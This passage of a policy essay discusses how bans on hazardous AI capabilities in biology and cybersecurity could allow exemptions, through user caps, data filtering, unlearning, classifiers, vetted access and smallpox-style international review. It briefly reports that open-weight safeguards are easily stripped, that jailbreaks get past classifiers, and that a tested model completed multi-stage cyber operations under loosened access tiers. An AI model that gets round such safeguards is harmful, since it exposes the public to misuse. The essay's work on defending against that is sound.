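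Counting *users* is the most useful replacement. Suppose that each year one approved user in 1,000 turns out to be malicious or has an account stolen. With 20 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 2%. With 200 it is

*1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%*

and with 20,000 it is practically certain. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. A cap on users only works if each account belongs to one person. If a company shares a login among its staff, or lets a program send requests day and night, the regulator is counting the wrong thing.

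*Computing capacity* looks more like a vessel limit, since the number of chips at a site restricts how much text a model can produce. But a dangerous answer may be short. A site that can generate 1,000 words a second can produce a 3,000-word set of laboratory instructions in three seconds. A cap low enough to prevent that would leave the vaccine developers without a usable model. A cap is more useful against attacks that need volume, such as probing thousands of networks for the same flaw. A regulator could reasonably limit a security firm to the capacity it needs to test its clients' systems, but would have to lower the cap regularly as developers learned to get more output from each chip.

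*Named hosting sites* are the closest match to anything in the annex. A developer could keep the restricted model at a few declared data centres and let approved people use it remotely. This is easier than in chemistry because a vial of saxitoxin has to travel to the laboratory that needs it, while researchers anywhere can send questions to a model that stays where it is. Theft is harder to detect, however. Inspectors can find missing sarin by comparing what a facility made with what it used, shipped and has left, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original behind, so counting copies at the site would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to check who can reach the model's files and how much data leaves the building.

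*Logged sessions* would replace the declarations of what a facility consumed and why. A log shows who asked what, for which project, and what the model answered. Inspectors could look at a sample and ask about anything that didn't fit. But logs are a serious burden on honest users. A drug company's questions reveal its unpatented molecules, and a security tester's reveal flaws that a client hasn't fixed, so the logs would be worth stealing. The chemical convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, and an AI rule would need one too. Logs also work only after the fact, and a dangerous answer isn't used up the way sarin is, because the person who read it still knows it and can tell someone else.

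None of these is as good as a limit in grams. The best substitute is probably to cap the number of named users at a declared site and keep logs. Computing limits are worth adding mainly for cyber work.

### A licence for an AI capability

The other conditions translate more directly. A closed list of purposes is worthwhile, but it won't exclude much by itself, because any sensible list would include research, and almost anything can count as research. Most of the restriction in the Schedule 1 rules comes from limits on amounts and places. Inspectors at the 10-kilogram facilities check whether the facility makes any undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, whether the quantities fit the declared purpose, and whether anyone has diverted the chemicals. At a data centre, they could check whether the host runs any undeclared restricted model, whether the sessions fit the users' projects, and whether anyone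 has copied the model or lent out an account.

An invented licence for a vaccine institute might read:

> The Institute may use the model to develop vaccines against the two viruses named in the annex. Up to 25 named staff may use it, and only through the declared host. The host keeps a record of each session for two years and shows it to inspectors on request. The Institute may not give anyone else access. During an outbreak the host may admit further staff at once, but must notify the regulator by the time they start work.

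The first four sentences follow the Schedule 1 rules on quantity, purpose, site, declaration, inspection and retransfer, and the last follows paragraph 5bis. A licence for security teams would need the same provision as 5bis, because a 30-day wait would be even worse for a hospital under cyber attack than for a shellfish laboratory. It should also limit the number of extra staff, just as 5bis sets a limit, or people would claim an outbreak whenever they were busy.

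Britain exempts some uses from licensing, including the use of ricin that a manufacturer has bound to a test plate, because nobody can remove the poison from the plate. The AI equivalent is a tool with limited output, such as the hosted toxicity predictor that returns only "reject" for the most poisonous molecules. The exemption should cover the tool but not the underlying model, just as Britain exempts the test plate but still requires a licence to make ricin.

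All of this depends on the host having the only copies of the model. If a copy is published or stolen, a 26th person can run it at home.

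## Choosing where the restriction acts: data, weights or answers

A thief who copied the vaccine institute's model would get everything it had learned, including knowledge that the host blocked its other customers from accessing. The thief would get much less if the developer had never trained the model on that material, but then the model would have been of little use to the institute.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. When it predicts badly, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, or trained parameters. The developer then runs the finished model, or lets others run it, to answer requests. A developer can therefore restrict a capability by leaving documents out of the training data, changing the weights afterwards, or blocking particular answers. Anyone drafting a rule needs to know which of these it would require,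 because the choice affects what other users lose and whether anyone can be exempted.

### Filtering text before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several medium-sized language models from scratch, removing documents about hazardous biology from the training text of some of them. They used another AI model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, and a program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in. The strictest filter deleted the rest. Milder versions sent some or all of the rest to a small classifier, which kept those that looked like ordinary biology. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

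The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test. The unfiltered model got 43% of the remaining questions right and the strictly filtered one got 35%, while guessing would get 25%. In a harder format that kept the model from comparing the options, strict filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, no better than chance. The average on four general tests hardly changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

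Filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not much retraining, though they think an attacker might struggle to collect good material for it. A filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone pasted into the request, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the right documents.

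Even the milder filter mistakenly removed a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. On one test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. These mistakes probably matter less than they seem to, because a model can learn about Crohn's disease from thousands of other documents.

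The effect on virologists is a bigger worry, and the experiment couldn't measure it. The researchers used high-school and college questions to check that the models still knew harmless biology, but they excluded virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. One sample question from the hazardous test asks which virus-based carrier delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist needs to know that, but the researchers counted a model's failure to answer as a success.

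O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, it would probably work poorly in cybersecurity, because a model that has learned to program from ordinary code already has much of the skill needed to write an exploit.

### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

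Evo 2 is a genome model, which learns to predict the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It was trained on over 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, humans and much else, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Because the developers were going to publish the weights, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. They kept those of bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria.

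Researchers have used the Evo models to design complete phage genomes based on a small natural phage. Sixteen of the designs, about 5.6% of those tried, produced working phages, according to ScienceBlog. *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence* reports that the targets were strains of *E. coli*, including resistant ones. Such phages might one day treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics, though each would first need extensive testing. The exclusion by organism allowed this work, which a ban on AI systems "able to design viruses" would have stopped.

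The exclusion made Evo 2 less useful to people who study human viruses. ScienceBlog reports that the model does no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. Chan and colleagues note that scientists used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Evo 2 would be a poor tool for this work in the next pandemic. The exclusion also covers viruses that infect wheat and honeybees but not people, which is broader than necessary if its purpose is to prevent human pandemics.

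Nobody can measure exactly what Evo 2 lost through data filtering, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with smaller protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of each size with and without viral proteins, then tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. Larger models predicted better, but on viral proteins the filtered models gained only about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they gained 99% as much.

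The filter separated viruses from everything else quite cleanly. Among the viruses, however, the largest model's predictions worsened mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed for the influenza family. This is probably because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had the furthest to fall. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a filter meant to prevent pandemics could considerably hinder an HIV researcher and barely affect someone working on influenza. The evidence is thin, with only six sets of measurements for retroviruses and nine for the influenza family.

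The results were more encouraging when the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, because the models got worse mostly at those families. A drafter might therefore be able to name a few families and spare the rest of virology. But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, so filtering alone doesn't last once the weights are public.

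A legitimate laboratory could use the same further training to restore the capability. Anyone who has the data can do this with an open-weight biological model, without being granted an exemption, which is a good reason to consider controlling the data.

### Tiers for new pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The table simplifies the definitions and gives each level's main condition of access.

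| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity |
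| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening beforehand |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way, through the OpenSAFELY system. Scientists could train a model inside the environment but couldn't take away its weights if the training data was highly hazardous.

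The rules would cover only newly created data, so nobody would have to withdraw data that is already public. They would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which resembles the exception that chemical weapons negotiators eventually made for saxitoxin.

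This arrangement suits a vaccine laboratory better than a filtered model does, because the laboratory can apply for the data and train the model it needs. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. They also expect secure environments with enough computing power for AI to be expensive, and want Congress to pay for building them.

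The definitions still need work. The proposal criticises existing American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but defines every restricted level by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. The board is supposed to replace this wording with named viral families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two universities could classify the same experiment differently. BDL-1 is also broad, since it could include the genome of any plant virus sequenced next year, though its controls are mild.

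The scheme assumes that a model needs data about a kind of virus to become good at working with it. Maiwald and colleagues' results support this, since their models learned little from related viruses about a family missing from the training data. Maiwald is also an author of the data proposal, so the support isn't fully independent. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could infer dangerous properties from plain genetic sequences, many of which are already public.

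### Erasing knowledge from the weights

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. In a typical method, the developer assembles material for the model to forget and material for it to keep. The developer then trains the model further, changing its weights so that its internal processing of the unwanted material becomes useless while its processing of the rest changes as little as possible. This costs far less than training a new model on filtered text.

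Much of this research goes back to 2024, when Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark and an unlearning method called RMU. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). RMU lowered models' scores on these hazardous questions and kept most of their general knowledge, but it also made them less accurate on harmless virology.

Newer methods haven't solved this problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three benchmarks designed to measure the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep, which confirm that standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without damaging closely related harmless expertise. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) likewise found a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping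 a model useful. It cautions that a low WMDP score isn't enough to show that a model has forgotten selectively, since a model that had forgotten all of biology would also score low.

One result shows how much damage a general test could hide. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered one model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. That looks like a bargain. But if each subject counted equally and the whole loss fell on one of them, the score for that subject would have dropped by

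*0.85 × 57 ≈ 48 points*

The average score can't rule out a serious drop in the model's performance on computer security, the subject defenders care about, although nothing suggests that one occurred. A regulator who accepts unlearning as a safeguard should therefore ask for separate scores in the neighbouring legitimate fields, which in biology include vaccine design and clinical virology.

Unlearning also gives weak assurance that the hazardous knowledge is gone. People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper machines, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that compression can make existing unlearning methods fail. A certificate for the original model might therefore not be valid for the compressed version that people use.

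Exemptions are easier with unlearning than with filtered data, because the developer still has the original weights and can host them for a vaccine laboratory while everyone else gets the altered version. The method that lowered the cybersecurity score is more flexible still. It redirects the model's internal activity as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so a host could presumably turn it off for an approved user.

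### Blocking the answer

Developers can leave the knowledge in place and stop the model from sharing it. In *refusal training*, they reward the model for declining harmful requests until it does so by default. This behaviour is part of the weights, so it is the same for every user unless the developer trains another version. A safety classifier is a separate program that can check the request, the answer or both.

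Because the classifier is separate from the model, the host can apply different rules to different accounts. A hospital's security team could get help with exploits while a stranger who asks the same question gets a refusal. Anthropic did something like this when it offered one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The host can also correct a mistake, such as a classifier blocking questions about a new vaccine, within hours and without retraining the model.

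Blocking answers with classifiers leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights can use it. Classifiers also block legitimate work, and how often they do so has to be measured separately for each field. But because the knowledge is still in the model, the host can later give access to anyone it chooses.

### Matching the method to the exemption

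The table compares the methods from the point of view of a vaccine laboratory that needs a restricted capability.

| Method | How the laboratory could get the capability | Does the restriction last once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Use a second model, or supply the missing material | Partly, if the missing data is hard to get |
| Unlearning or refusal training | Use another version that the developer hosts | Often not |
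| Safety classifier | Ask the host to change the rules for its account | No |

If a law required developers to filter their training data, an exemption for vaccine research wouldn't give researchers access to the missing knowledge, because the filtered model would never have learned it. The drafter would have to let developers train an unfiltered model for approved users, which could double the cost of training, or find some other way to add the knowledge.

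O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to give trusted users access to knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. The model can still use documents supplied with a request, so a host could connect it to a library of restricted papers for those users only. This would work best for questions that a paper answers directly. It would probably help less with troubleshooting, where a virologist relies on experience that nobody has written down in one place. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines the hazardous knowledge to a small group of weights, which the developer can then remove from the public version and keep in the version for approved users. If this works for the largest models, it would resolve much of the conflict between removing knowledge thoroughly and exempting approved users, though the public version would still be less useful to virologists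 without approval.

### Why open weights push the ban wider

Arrangements that depend on a host cannot restrict a model that anyone can download. RAND, an American research institute, found in a 2026 study that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models fairly easily. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, wants "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". Managed access is a sensible aim, but it only works for hosted models.

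A drafter who accounts for the removal of safeguards will judge an open-weight model by what it can do without them. Refusal training and classifiers then count for almost nothing, and a developer can publish a model only if it lacks the forbidden ability altogether. A ban on troubleshooting in virology would therefore cover every general model that is good at biology. It would stop a university from downloading such a model for cancer research, and a hospital from running one on its own machines to keep patient records private. An exemption for approved users wouldn't help them much, because they would usually have to use somebody else's servers.

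A release ban would also affect specialised tools. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A ban would come too late for these tools and would mainly stop researchers from publishing improved versions.

There is still a case for some limit on release, since nobody can recall published copies. The case is strongest for specialised models trained on the most hazardous data, such as BDL-4 data, because few people need them and those who do could use a hosted copy. A blanket ban on releasing general models is much harder to justify. A narrower rule could let developers publish a model if they had filtered out a short list of hazardous subjects and shown that the knowledge was hard to restore. The regulator would have to test the model after specialists had tried to restore that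 knowledge, since an attacker could modify the published version.

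## Giving vetted researchers access

Under vetted access, a developer that hosts a model unlocks a restricted capability for a customer only after checking who the customer is and what the work is for. A capability ban that exempted vaccine research would need checks like these, and AI companies have already started running them.

### What the companies check

In October 2026 Anthropic combined its schemes for security professionals into one programme with three tiers. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

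| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Writing exploits, authorised penetration testing | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

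An individual who applies for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access must also declare that it runs background checks and protects its accounts against theft, and show evidence of real testing work, such as an industry accreditation. User caps like these, set at 75 and 25, could serve the same purpose as the one-tonne ceiling on nerve agents.

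The access tier greatly affects how much of an attack the model will carry out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic mostly intended the low success rate under Defense Access, which is for studying attacks, not carrying them out. But the four successes suggest that someone who can show a passport and describe a plausible job could occasionally get the model to complete a whole attack.

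Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. The default retention period for its Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the published rules don't provide for review by anyone outside the company. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

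Giving defenders access appears to have large benefits. Anthropic says partners in Project Glasswing, one of the schemes it merged, found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. This figure includes flaws that may not have been fixed. A regulator judging the programme's fairness would also need to know how many applicants Anthropic had refused, where they were and why it refused them.

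For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, members can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on. This access can help drug researchers, because the first step towards many drugs is designing a protein that attaches to a particular target. When outside laboratories tested such proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. When the model was released in September 2026, only certain US organisations had access to it. Life scientists can now apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2.

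OpenAI's cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the company later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove they are defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the permitted work as authorised and defensive.

In biology, OpenAI vets institutions more than individuals. Under its *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of their organisation or its users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research.

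Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. In November 2024, the company began letting academic researchers apply for the model's weights, for non-commercial use only. Researchers who receive the weights have more freedom than they would with a hosted model, but the company can't see what they do with their copies.

### The chikungunya proposal

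Checking an applicant's identity is much easier than finding out what the applicant intends. A threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026 described five cases of worrying biology work done with its models. One involved a grant proposal on modifying chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain.

Anthropic could not tell whether the aims were benign. The science alone would rarely settle this. The first licensed chikungunya vaccine is a virus that its developers weakened by deleting part of a gene, so they too must have planned to modify it. The stated purpose doesn't help much either, because anyone writing a grant proposal has good reason to make the work sound useful.

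Anthropic acted instead because the users had concealed their location and purpose. Its findings "met some skepticism", according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard. Some doubt is fair, since Anthropic chose the cases and has an interest in seeming vigilant. But its account is more believable because it admitted that it couldn't establish the users' aims, whereas a company that wanted only to impress people would have said they were terrorists.

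A company can reasonably act on a user hiding their location, but this is weaker evidence of malice than it looks. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for biology and ten of them are malicious. Eight of the ten hide their location, and so do 2% of the honest users, perhaps because they live in a country the company doesn't serve. That makes about 2,000 honest users and eight malicious ones, so only about one in 250 of the users hiding their location is dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on dangerous users being rare, which they surely are.

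Hiding the purpose of the work is probably more suspicious than hiding a location, although a drug company may do it to protect a patent. If someone hides both and asks for help with a dangerous virus, the AI company has good reason to stop and ask questions, but it doesn't have proof of a weapons programme.

A well-organised attacker might pass vetting with real credentials. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation working on medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat had real scientists and laboratories and a mission that fitted its research requests, so it might well have passed OpenAI's test. Vetting an institution also doesn't rule out a malicious employee. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

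Vetting is still worth doing. It attaches a name to each request, which should deter people who fear being traced, and it makes opening many fake accounts much harder. It also gives the company something to compare later behaviour with. If an institute joined to work on measles and its staff start asking about nerve agents, the company can notice the change without knowing their intentions. This means most of the protection has to come from monitoring what members do after they join, and an exemption that checks people only once would lose that protection.

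### Who is left out

Applicants from a known institution are much easier to check, so people without one have more trouble getting access. A doctoral student with an idea for a vaccine can't join OpenAI's biology programme on her own authority. An independent security researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, even if he writes exploits for clients for a living.

Small firms can apply for Red Team Access, but the conditions are hard for the smallest to meet. A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, which rules out a one-person firm, however skilled. Under OpenAI's contract for cyber access, customers must cover any third party's losses if someone uses their credentials in violation of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's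 liability don't apply. A large bank can absorb that risk, but a two-person firm may decide not to sign.

Scientists in some countries can do the least about being refused access. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models lasted less than three weeks, but location still matters. In an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. That is a sensible concern about a firm whose government can demand its passwords, but the firm can't fix this as it could a missing certificate.

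If biology programmes adopt the same criterion, they may exclude the people with the most reason to apply. Chikungunya is mainly a disease of the tropics, where many laboratories have little money and few formal ties to American companies. A virologist there who disguises her location because the company doesn't serve her country also starts to look like the users in the threat report.

One reply is that every safeguard excludes somebody. Few people think it unjust that a private citizen can't order sarin, and a company that admitted everyone who seemed well-intentioned would have no safeguard. Excluded users can still use the public models for ordinary work, and Anthropic passes research questions that Fable 5.1 won't answer to its Opus models.

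This reply is right that some exclusion is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify every criterion. Some criteria track danger, since a firm that registered last week is more likely to be a front than one that has traded for years. Others mainly save the AI company the work of checking applicants. A student isn't more likely to build a weapon because her university has no service agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI may learn little about her from such an agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do. If so, institutional standing is an even weaker measure of safety, because institutions employ the people best able to misuse the model. Their employees are easier to trace, which is an advantage, but an independent researcher who accepts an identity check and logging is traceable too.

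### Public vetting, shared vetting and free access

When a company sets a criterion because checking people is expensive, someone else could pay for the checking. A public body could vet independent researchers and people at small institutions, then give successful applicants a certificate that companies would have to consider. The body could borrow from existing rules on pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to possess certain dangerous agents applies for registration with one of two federal agencies, APHIS or CDC, using their *Application for Laboratory Registration*. A registered laboratory has already shown a government who it is and how it handles dangerous material, so an AI company would have less to check. Registration wouldn't help someone who designs proteins on a computer and never touches a pathogen, so the body would need a separate route for computational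 work.

NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has outlined a biosecurity "seal of approval". Its holders would assess the risks before doing dangerous research, publishing sensitive results or supplying dual-use goods or services to the public. A seal like this could show an AI company that an institution behaves responsibly, which is more useful than knowing that it is famous. It would do little for people who don't belong to an institution.

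Mutual recognition would let a researcher pass one thorough check and show the result to several companies. It sounds riskier than separate checks, because an impostor who fooled one examiner would get in everywhere. But an impostor facing separate checks can apply to every company and needs to fool only one. If each of two companies catches 90% of impostors, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is

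*1 − 0.9² = 19%*

An impostor has a 10% chance of passing one shared check of the same quality. A failure of the shared check does more damage, because the impostor gets both models, and a mistaken refusal would shut an honest researcher out of both. A shared system would therefore need a quick way to cancel certificates and a proper appeal process.

Researchers can already get free access, though mostly for ordinary use. In August 2026 Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Its AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits, and by October it had partnered with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). OpenAI has supported smaller security teams, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep, and invited others with a record in open-source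 security to apply for grants, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

Free credits help scientists who can't afford a model, but they still need to go through the verification programme to have its biology restrictions lifted. Applicants for AI for Science credits also go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic treats its decisions as final. Making vetted access free for applicants would mean covering the cost of the check itself, including any security equipment they have to buy.

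### Should a company issue the licences?

States decide who may have which pathogens and controlled chemicals, but they often delegate the daily work. In Canada, for example, two federal agencies regulate work with human and animal pathogens, while the University of British Columbia requires its researchers to get a biosafety certificate before they use biohazards, according to its website. The university makes many of the decisions, but federal regulators oversee it.

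AI companies are in some ways well placed to vet researchers. They know what their models can do, hold the logs, and can cut off a suspicious account in minutes. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is far shorter than the six or eight weeks that food-safety laboratories once waited for saxitoxin. A government licence does not guarantee good judgement either, as the nationality order showed.

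Anthropic's conflict of interest is harder to excuse. The company has its own biology laboratory, intends to run early-stage drug programmes, and reportedly bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. But a small biotechnology firm that applies for access to Mythos may have to describe its plans to a future competitor and let it store the firm's questions for a month. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused a rival or misused anyone's data, but applicants shouldn't have to trust that the company licensing their access never will.

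Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would reduce the problem. Customers would store the data on infrastructure they control, automated monitoring would continue, and by default the customer would do any human review. This suits a drug company with secrets to protect, but not cases where the organisation itself is the suspect, because an organisation like Biopreparat would be reviewing its own logs.

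The US government helped to develop Anthropic's biology programme and already takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. A refused applicant may therefore not know whether the company or the government objected, or whom to challenge. An international ban could hardly rely on this arrangement, because other governments would be asking their scientists to seek an exemption from a foreign company advised by a foreign state.

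It would be better for companies to handle daily checks and emergency suspensions, and for public authorities to set the criteria and make the final decision. A company could suspend an account at once, but would have to give the user a reason and send the case to an independent body within, say, two weeks. That body could include scientists from several countries and would need authority to order access as well as refuse it. Companies would object to being forced to serve someone they distrust, and the body should let them refuse when they can show specific evidence of danger, but not merely because they don't know the user's university.

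## International supervision of the most dangerous work: the smallpox precedent

An international committee of scientists already reviews requests to work with variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that vaccination had eradicated it, and no animal carries the virus, so the only known variola left is in laboratories. Governments have argued since then about whether to destroy these stocks, but so far they have kept them under rules that work much like a narrow exemption from a ban.

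### Two repositories and four missed dates

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) recounts that by the mid-1980s countries had moved all known stocks of the virus to two centres, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Russia. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk. The hosts were not chosen for having clean records, since VECTOR began as part of Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet weapons programme.

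A WHO committee recommended destroying the virus in 1986. Several dates for doing so came and went.

| Last date for keeping the virus | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1993 | Expert committee, 1990 | Scientists raised concerns, and nobody destroyed the stocks |
| 30 June 1995 | Expert committee, 1994 | WHO's Executive Board postponed the question |
| 30 June 1999 | World Health Assembly, 1996 | The Assembly allowed retention until 2002 |
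| 2002 | World Health Assembly, 1999 | The Assembly extended retention and set no new date |

When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, 79 replied, and 74 of those favoured destroying the virus. Experts were more divided. Of the nine whose views WHO recorded in January 1999, five wanted the virus destroyed by June, two wanted it destroyed eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

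In May 1999, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, settled the matter for a while with resolution 52.10. It authorised "temporary retention" of the virus until 2002 at the latest for further international research, which was supposed to make keeping the virus unnecessary. It also asked for a new group of experts to establish what research, "if any", had to happen before governments could agree on a date for destruction.

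The Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks. In the resolution reproduced in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), it extended retention until research results allowed a consensus on when to destroy them. According to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011), Russia and the United States wanted to wait five years before discussing a date, while many other countries wanted prompt destruction. After two days of dispute, they agreed to return to the subject in three years. The Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024 and plans to review the question again by 2029.

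The destruction dates failed partly because the virus would be kept if no one acted. Even the 1996 resolution required a further decision before anyone could destroy it. The 2002 limit was worded more strictly, but the body that set it could also lift it.

### How a project gets permission

The group created under resolution 52.10 is the WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research. It began with 16 members, drawn from every WHO region. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) describes the original procedure, and later resolutions and reports fill in the rest:

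1. Scientists write a proposal with a defined result and an end date.
2. A subcommittee of five reviews it before it goes to a funder. Under the original plan, the reviewers had four weeks. Each of the two centres that hold the virus had one of the five seats.
3. The reviewers judge whether the work fits the agreed research priorities. It must also be "of public health benefit for humanity", according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024).
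4. WHO's Secretariat decides whether to approve the project. In 2018 it approved ten continuing projects after the committee had assessed them.
5. The scientists do the work in the maximum-containment laboratory at Atlanta or Koltsovo, VECTOR's home town, with that centre's permission.
6. The committee reviews progress, and WHO reports to the Assembly every year. WHO must also make the results and their benefits available to all its members.

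Under this procedure, decisions about single projects are quick and decisions about policy are very slow. This is sensible, because a scientist shouldn't have to wait for the world's governments to vote on a project, but those governments should decide whether the programme continues.

Although the hosts know the work best, giving them two seats is a weakness because they have an interest in its continuing. According to WHO's report on the committee's 2014 meeting, every live-virus proposal that the subcommittee had approved in 2013–2014 was a request to extend existing work, which adds to the suspicion that projects rarely end.

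WHO also has to inspect both sites every two years. In 2014 and 2015 its inspectors used a European laboratory standard covering 16 areas of risk management, and staff from each repository observed the other's inspection, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016). Inspectors usually come after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms, so they can enter areas that are hard to reach when people are handling live virus. WHO publishes their reports with sensitive details removed.

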